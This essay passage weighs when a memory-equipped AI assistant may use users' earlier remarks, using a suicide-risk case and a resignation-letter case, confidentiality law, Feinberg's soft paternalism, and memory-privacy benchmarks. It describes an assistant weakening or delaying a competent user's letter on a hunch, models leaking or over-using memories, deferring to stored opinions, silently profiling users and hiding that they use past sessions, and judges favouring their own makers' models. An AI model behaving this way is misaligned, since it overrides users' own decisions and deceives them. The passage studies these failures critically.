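The best argument for the notes comes from the purpose of the setting. People tell someone that they are thinking of suicide partly because they want help, even when they have mixed feelings about accepting it. If the assistant uses Monday's remark to look after Ravi on Thursday, it serves the purpose for which he spoke. A person planning an attack has no such purpose, so that case needs an argument like the one for reporting infectious diseases, where a duty to other people limits confidentiality. A general assistant has no medical mission to appeal to, but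 it is hard to think of a setting where people ask for help that exists even partly to help someone commit murder.

The same purpose is also the best argument against the notes. The system can protect Ravi on Thursday only because he spoke openly on Monday. If people learn that the system will remember a bleak remark in later chats, some will stop making such remarks, and the system will lose the information it needs to protect them. Cox and colleagues found that people who began with painful subjects were more comfortable with a chatbot that promised to forget. NDTV's *ChatGPT's New 'Duty To Warn'* raises the same worry about alerts to friends and relatives.

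When looking back only leads to a more careful answer, the danger to trust seems too small to outweigh a life. Keeping the notes hidden is harder to defend. Someone planning an attack would delete a note if they could. That is a reason not to let every user delete notes, but it doesn't justify preventing Ravi from learning that a note exists or correcting it.

### What doctors and therapists may do

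Medicine and therapy have long had exceptions to confidentiality, and the best known was established after a murder. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient presents a serious danger of violence.

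The threshold varies. California's later statute refers to a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. HIPAA lets American health providers disclose information to prevent a "serious and imminent threat" to anyone, including the patient. Britain's General Medical Council says doctors may disclose information to protect others from death or serious harm, but should usually respect a competent adult's refusal if only that adult is at risk.

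OpenAI's rules for contacting outsiders are broadly similar. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged accounts, and the company notifies the police when there is an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The user need not have named a target, a method or a time, so OpenAI's test is looser than California's. In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. It now offers adults Trusted Contact, which lets them choose in advance someone to alert. ChatGPT warns the user before any alert, and human reviewers decide whether to send it.

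But these exceptions are for telling *other people*. A doctor needs no exception to remember what a patient said earlier, and may be negligent for failing to check. In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld a malpractice finding against a government hospital whose patient had killed his partner. Among other failures, the hospital's doctors had not obtained his earlier medical records, which described violence towards his former wife. A safety summary is closer to those records than to the warning that nobody gave Tarasoff, so the medical comparison supports it quite strongly. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Jablonski's doctors were treating him, while Ravi may only have wanted to ask about tablets.

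Duties to warn may also cause the harm that critics of the notes fear. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that dangerous patients stop confiding or therapists avoid treating them. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so a single study can't settle whether these laws increase homicides. But it suggests that a company should be slower to contact outsiders than to adjust an answer.

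### Whether the argument extends to Dana

Dana's case differs from Ravi's in almost every respect that makes his persuasive.

| | Ravi's question about tablets | Dana's resignation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | He may die | She may lose income and some independence |
| Urgency | Possibly hours | Usually days or weeks, including a notice period |
| Reversibility | None | Partial: she can decide not to send the letter, ask to withdraw it or find another job |
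| Evidence | His own words, three days old, about his own future | A remark, three months old, about someone else's temper |
| What the assistant would do | Withhold dangerous details and offer support | Ask a question, or weaken or delay the letter |

The less likely of the two harms gives a company more reason to act because it is more serious. In the invented numbers used earlier, there was a 12% chance that a flagged user showed real signs of suicidal planning and a 25% chance that Dana was under pressure. A company can reasonably act on a 12% chance of such a grave danger, because a careful answer is a fairly small burden on the other 88%. A 25% chance that Dana's partner has influenced her career decision doesn't justify much, especially since ordinary influence may leave the decision entirely her own.

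Leaving out the details Ravi wants may protect him, because the details themselves are dangerous. Dana's letter isn't dangerous, and she could write one herself in ten minutes. If the assistant weakens it, she gets a worse letter and her partner has no less power over her.

Dana may have more to lose than this suggests. Abusers often isolate their partners by driving them out of work, and controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. If she had written in March that her partner took her wages and threatened to hurt her unless she resigned, her case would be much closer to Ravi's, and ignoring the remark would be hard to defend, because she would have described abuse. She actually wrote "My partner gets angry when I work late", and the seriousness of abuse doesn't make that remark evidence of it.

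### Checking that a grave choice is voluntary

A defender of the June question could appeal to Dana's freedom instead of comparing the question with emergencies. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986) as soft paternalism, which allows interference with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Feinberg thought that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice should be.

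On this view, a brief question treats Dana with respect. If her partner has forced her to resign, an assistant that writes the letter without comment carries out the partner's wishes, not hers. If nobody has forced her, the question takes her only a few seconds. Similarly, in Britain an independent assessor interviews people who want to donate an organ while alive to check that nobody has pressured or paid them, and few people think this insults the donors.

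The reply is that competent adults don't have to account for their reasons. In *Re T* (1992), a case about refusing medical treatment, the English judge Lord Donaldson held that the right to choose exists whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". People resign, marry, move abroad and leave religions for reasons they never explain to anyone. If they had to justify these choices to software first, it would be supervising their lives.

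*Re T* supports the paternalist more than that quotation suggests. A pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after talking alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that the doctors could give her the transfusion, partly because her mother's influence had overborne her will. So the right to keep one's reasons private depends on the decision being one's own. But the woman's life was at stake, the pressure was only hours old, and her doctors already had a duty to care for her, none of which is true of Dana and her assistant.

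The example of organ donors also weakens the case for using the March remark. The assessor interviews every living donor, so they don't need to search anyone's past confidences for a reason to be suspicious. A soft paternalist who thinks resigning is serious enough to check could have the assistant ask everyone who wants a resignation letter whether the decision is their own. That might be annoying, but it would not single out Dana for having once mentioned her partner. Under Feinberg's principle, once she has answered that the decision is hers, the assistant has no soft-paternalist reason to delay the letter unless something in her answer suggests otherwise.

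## How an assistant could decide case by case

No single rule will cover every request, though asking everyone the same question might work for resignation letters. Memory software can show the assistant an old remark in any conversation, and the assistant has to decide whether and how to use it.

### What companion users objected to

The fullest proposal for making that decision comes from a study of AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or role-play. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of products such as Xingye, Doubao and Character.AI. Six exploratory interviews covered characters and relationships more generally. The findings come from the other eight, which covered particular occasions when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unprompted.

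Some users objected when a companion reopened a subject they considered closed. One companion kept returning to the details of a painful experience while the user tried to move on. Another user had deliberately started a new conversation for a new task and didn't want an earlier personal problem brought into it. Dana also opened a new chat in June, which is some evidence that she wanted a fresh start, though many people open new chats out of habit.

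Users also resisted companions that inferred personality traits from single episodes. One companion treated a user as introverted in every situation, although the user was sometimes outgoing. Another assumed that someone who often confided in it wanted a listener and not guidance. Users also objected when companions held them to old preferences. When one user asked for something iced, the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. The user complained, "He does not respect my current choice." An assistant that counted the March remark against Dana's decision in June would make the same mistake with more at stake.

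But the same group wanted companions to remember things. One user was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Users also wanted different kinds of control. One wanted the companion to ask before using any memory, and three others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it kept. Eight interviews can't show how common these views are, and people who choose a companion have invited more familiarity than someone who wants a letter. If even they find some reminders intrusive, Dana probably would too, but we can infer less about her from their pleasure in shared memories.

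### The Reconsider procedure

Guo and colleagues turned these findings into Reconsider, a set of written instructions for a model to follow as it answers. The aim is to use the smallest amount of remembered material that lets the model take the current message seriously. For each remembered item, the model works through five checks in order:

1. Validity: whose information is it, when does it date from, and does it still hold?
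2. Permission: may the model use it in this way now? If the user has said not to mention something, hinting at it also breaks the rule.
3. Added value: what would go wrong without it, such as a missed answer or an unsuitable suggestion? A similar topic is not enough.
4. Present justification: why is this the right moment?
5. Scope: how much does the item really support? One bad night doesn't define a personality, and the model should not extrapolate to habits or motives.

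Doing well on one check can't make up for failing another. For each remembered item, the model then either ignores it, uses it silently to shape the answer, mentions it, or asks first. It asks first when the item would probably help but permission to use it is unclear. The question should be easy to decline and should not reveal what the model remembers. If the user has ruled an item out, the model drops it without asking.

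The permission check is the closest to contextual integrity, because it concerns the terms on which the user spoke. It is also the hardest to apply, since people like Dana rarely state any terms. In most everyday cases it will give no clear answer, and the assistant will have to rely on the other four checks.

Reconsider also can't hide remembered items from the model, because every item stays in the prompt, even those the model is instructed to ignore. A company that needs to exclude an item reliably has to keep it out of the prompt.

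### How well Reconsider worked

Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios based on what the eight users had told them, each with a new message and some background about the user. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) answered every scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules, such as not inventing history. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of answers without knowing which was which.

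Of the two judges, GPT-6 Pro preferred the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs and the other answer in 21.3%, while Fable 5.1 preferred Reconsider by 50.8% to 28.0%. The rest were ties. Both judges found clear gains for DeepSeek and Gemini, but the results for GPT and Claude were inconclusive.

Reconsider worked in one case where a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks said it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek brought up the sleeplessness and fear of failing again by suggesting that the user put them aside. With Reconsider, it suggested a good meal, a film or a walk. Reconsider failed in another case, where a user was sleeping badly over "that thing" and the background listed two worries, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Grok with Reconsider replied that it couldn't guess and named neither, although naming both would have helped the user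 explain.

The judges gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.34, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate rating task, each judge rated answers from its own company's model relatively higher than the other judge did, so the verdicts may partly reflect the judges' biases.

A bigger doubt is how much the memory rules contribute to Reconsider's gains, since it also contains general advice about conversation. In a follow-up test on DeepSeek and Claude, the researchers compared the full version with one that kept the general advice but left out the memory rules. The full version won by a net margin of only 6 points with one judge and 8 with the other. For DeepSeek alone the margin was about 10 points, compared with 35 to 41 in the main test, so most of DeepSeek's gain probably came from the general advice.

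Guo and colleagues plan a trial with users, but so far only AI judges have rated the answers, and they are a poor substitute. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people clearly preferred one of two answers, they chose the one written with their memories 45% of the time, while two automatic judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A similar bias may have led the judges to undervalue Reconsider, which encourages restraint. Reconsider offers good questions to ask, but it is not yet a proven method.

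### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, that test whether models use memory with restraint. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten users with about 147 remembered facts each and had models write messages on their behalf to people such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 decided in advance which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, and the researchers kept only the clear-cut cases. The benchmark therefore treats a model's opinion as the correct answer, a weakness that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found in earlier work of this kind.

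The 69% violation rate that later researchers quote is for one model, Qwen-3 32B. It is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, in five attempts at each of about 46 tasks. GPT-5 scored 25% and GPT-4o scored 15%, but GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be more careful, it left out more of both the inappropriate facts and the necessary ones.

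In CIMemories, a judge model counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it fully and explicitly. CIMemories would therefore record a violation if Dana's letter told her manager that her partner gets angry when she works late, but not if the assistant only used Dana's remark about her partner to infer that she was under pressure, and weakened the letter as a result.

PersistBench comes closer because it looks at how memories distort answers to the user. Its judge marks a leak when an answer brings in a memory merely because it is related in meaning, but not when the memory materially improves the answer. In one example, a question about dependency and individual responsibility led models to bring up the user's brother and his money troubles. A case counted as a failure if any of three answers leaked, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model.

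Another part of PersistBench tests models with neutral questions from users whose stored memories contain strong opinions. The median model deferred to the stored opinion in about 98% of cases. If the notes about Dana included her belief that a good partner always puts home first, an assistant might well build that belief into career advice that was supposed to be neutral.

PersistBench can't settle whether the assistant should use the March remark in June, because its definition of a leak depends on the answer. Someone who thinks the assistant should check for pressure would say the remark materially improved its response, while someone who thinks it should just write the letter would call that response a leak.

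*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested seven models using software that sorted memories under headings such as health, employment and finance before giving them to the model. The software could add new headings when needed. Leakage on PersistBench fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. Deference to stored opinions hardly changed. Sorting worked less well for memories that span several parts of life, as a remark about a partner's reaction to working late does.

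Ordinary requests can also lead an assistant to bring up sensitive memories. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants a quiet Saturday to "feel like myself again". An assistant that remembers the user's gender transition suggests reconnecting with the LGBTQ community, when painting or a bike ride would have been enough. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more unrequested use of the user's history, three of the four models scored between 51 and 83 with memory, and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 9 and 27. With one of the memory systems, adding one sentence urging restraint brought all four models close to zero. This is a limited success, because none of the test requests needed the sensitive history and ignoring it couldn't make an answer worse.

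None of these benchmarks tests whether a model uses memory to judge why a user wants something. Xu and colleagues say that silent profiling needs to be measured separately. *MemEmo* (2026) tests whether memory systems can work out the causes of a user's feelings, such as why they were upset ten months ago, so it rewards the inference and doesn't test restraint. PS-Bench comes closest. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* and found that harmless memories can make models treat a harmful request as innocent.

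Some evidence suggests that such judgements would be unfair as well as unreliable. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same emotional situations with different user profiles. Several of the best models interpreted the emotions more accurately when the profile described an advantaged person.

A proper test would give models the same request for a resignation letter with and without the March remark, then count how often they questioned the decision or weakened the letter. It would also have to include users who were under pressure, because otherwise a model that never questioned anyone would get a perfect score.

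### Six cases

*Dana's letter.* The March remark fails the third of Reconsider's checks because the letter will be just as good without it. It may also fail an earlier check, since it may be out of date and nobody stated the terms on which she made it. Nothing in her request makes this the time to discuss her home life, and a partner's anger about late nights doesn't show who decided that she should resign. The assistant should ignore the remark and write the letter.

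The checks can miss a pattern because they treat each item separately. Suppose Dana had also mentioned, in other chats, that her partner keeps her bank card and doesn't like her seeing friends. Each remark might fail the checks alone, but together they suggest that her partner is controlling her. If the software has already given the model all three remarks, the model should consider them together, which makes the case for asking an open question much stronger. That doesn't justify searching the old chats of everyone who resigns for such a pattern.

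If Dana asks outright, "Is my partner pushing me into this?", she has given the assistant permission and a reason to look back at earlier conversations. It should mention the remark, say how little can be concluded from it, and ask what has happened since.

The main danger is that the assistant will bring up too much. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models that were invited to use earlier context used the relevant memory more, but their answers also strayed further beyond it. In a smaller test, with 40 cases per model, three of the four models went beyond what the request called for in at least 80% of cases when users reopened a sensitive subject themselves. When Dana asks about her partner, she isn't inviting the assistant to discuss her sleep or her mother.

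Suppose Dana had begun the March chat by saying it was private. She may have meant only that the assistant shouldn't tell anyone else, in which case it could still use the remark with her. But the assistant should take the stricter reading and not use the remark at all, since she loses nothing by this in June, when the letter doesn't need it. It also shouldn't ask for permission, because the question itself could reopen the subject.

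A typed label is weaker than a temporary chat because the memory software may save a note anyway. Companies could have the software recognise the label and withhold the note from the model. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of a related skill, leaving out personal details that the user explicitly removed. A grave danger could still override the label, as it does with OpenAI's safety summaries.

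Dana once told an assistant that her friend Mira had stopped drinking, and now asks it for ideas for Mira's birthday dinner. The assistant can leave out wine bars without mentioning the remark. If Dana then asks it to write an invitation for the other guests, it shouldn't explain the choice of restaurant there, because Mira may not have told them that she stopped drinking. If Dana later cancels the dinner, the remark isn't evidence that she is avoiding Mira.

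The assistant also has to remember whose information it is. One of the companion users complained that an AI had put the user's academic details into materials about someone else, and PersistBench includes cases where models give a user's characteristics to a fictional person. If a note reads only "has stopped drinking", the assistant could easily mistake it for a fact about Dana.

*A wish that follows the assistant's own advice.* If Dana would still lose the July bonus by leaving now, the gap in the assistant's April advice passes all five checks, because she asked for the advice, the bonus could affect when she resigns, and she is about to act. The assistant should tell her about the bonus and its earlier suggestion before writing the letter, but it can't conclude that she is resigning because of that suggestion.

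Reconsider tells models to avoid phrases such as "I remember", but that advice suits a companion better than an assistant correcting an earlier answer. Dana needs to know that the earlier answer was incomplete, because she may have relied on other parts of it. The assistant can tell her this only if the software kept a record of the assistant's advice as well as notes about her.

Suppose Dana asks for another resignation letter years later, in 2029. By then she may have a different job and a different partner. The assistant couldn't tell that from a note that says only "partner", so it should ignore the note. One user of an AI companion suggested keeping a passing mood for a week, but a blind user's need for a screen reader lasts much longer, so the assistant can't decide what to keep by age alone.

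An old remark is also more likely to surprise Dana. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 conclusions that software had drawn from their own chats. On average, participants rated their comfort at 3.17 out of 5 when a conclusion was intrusive but unsurprising, and at 1.74 when it was both intrusive and surprising.

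*Memadapter* (2026) describes MemSyco-Bench, a test that includes 350 cases in which a model has to follow the latest valid memory instead of an outdated one. An assistant should do this when writing Dana's letter, but not if she asks in 2029 when she first thought of leaving her old job, because then she wants the outdated facts.

### Four remedies and their costs

When the assistant has good reason to check a decision, a neutral question about how Dana reached it reveals the least. But if the assistant asks only because of the March remark, Dana can't tell why, so she can't correct the suspicion behind the question. Asking everyone avoids this but interrupts many people who have nothing to discuss. Neutral questions also frustrate users who want continuity, like the one who was losing sleep over "that thing", because they have to repeat what they have already told the assistant.

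If the assistant names its source, Dana can reply that her partner no longer minds her hours. Monteiro and colleagues built software that linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. One participant wanted to be able to tell ChatGPT that a conclusion was wrong and that she had asked about the subject only once. But naming the source also reopens the subject, and it could expose Dana if her partner sees the screen. Doing so makes a justified use of memory more honest, but it doesn't justify a use that had no good reason.

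Keeping memories within projects can prevent the problem. If Dana wrote her apology in a project for home and her resignation letter in one for work, the remark would never reach the model. This is a stronger barrier than sorting memories under headings, which still gives the model all of them. But it doesn't help if Dana keeps everything in one project, as she may well do.

Strict separation can also block much useful memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only memories sufficiently similar to the request. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but models failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Projects are less drastic because the user chooses the boundaries, but someone who needs step-free venues would have to say so in every project unless the product also kept a short list of facts that the user wanted available everywhere.

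Letting stored guesses expire fits what several of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted. They objected when information useful for one task stayed available indefinitely, and one complained that ChatGPT treated a single mention as "a large core memory". Participants were also less comfortable with the platform using conclusions about their relationships (3.11 out of 5) than conclusions about their interests (4.17). The assistant could let its guesses expire but keep the facts that users chose to give it.

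Shorter memories may have another advantage. Cahyono found that a long memory alone raised the share of Gemini's answers that left out a critical point from 16% to 40%. But expiry can erase the early signs of pressure that builds up over many months. Expiry also achieves little if the software keeps the old chats and draws the same conclusion from them again. The assistants that Kaneko and colleagues simulated sometimes did this even after a user had corrected them. The software would have to delete the note and also stop using the old chat as evidence for that conclusion.

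Expiry seems the best default of the four for guesses about why someone wants something, because it mostly discards suspicions that the assistant had little reason to keep. But it doesn't stop an assistant from forming a new suspicion and acting on it without telling the user. Some developers ask for that kind of silence. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their adviser to tailor its replies to summaries of earlier sessions and not to state directly that it had them.

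Guo and colleagues warn that "Implicit use is still use", and this objection is strongest when the assistant hides a judgement. It is weaker when the assistant leaves wine bars off a list, because Dana can see which restaurants it suggested and would very likely approve of the reason if she heard it. But she has no way to tell that a sentence about hoping to return came from the assistant's doubt about her partner. An assistant can reasonably use facts silently to do what the user asked, but it shouldn't silently act on a conclusion about why they asked. If it has a doubt it isn't prepared to raise with Dana, it should write the letter it would have written without the doubt.
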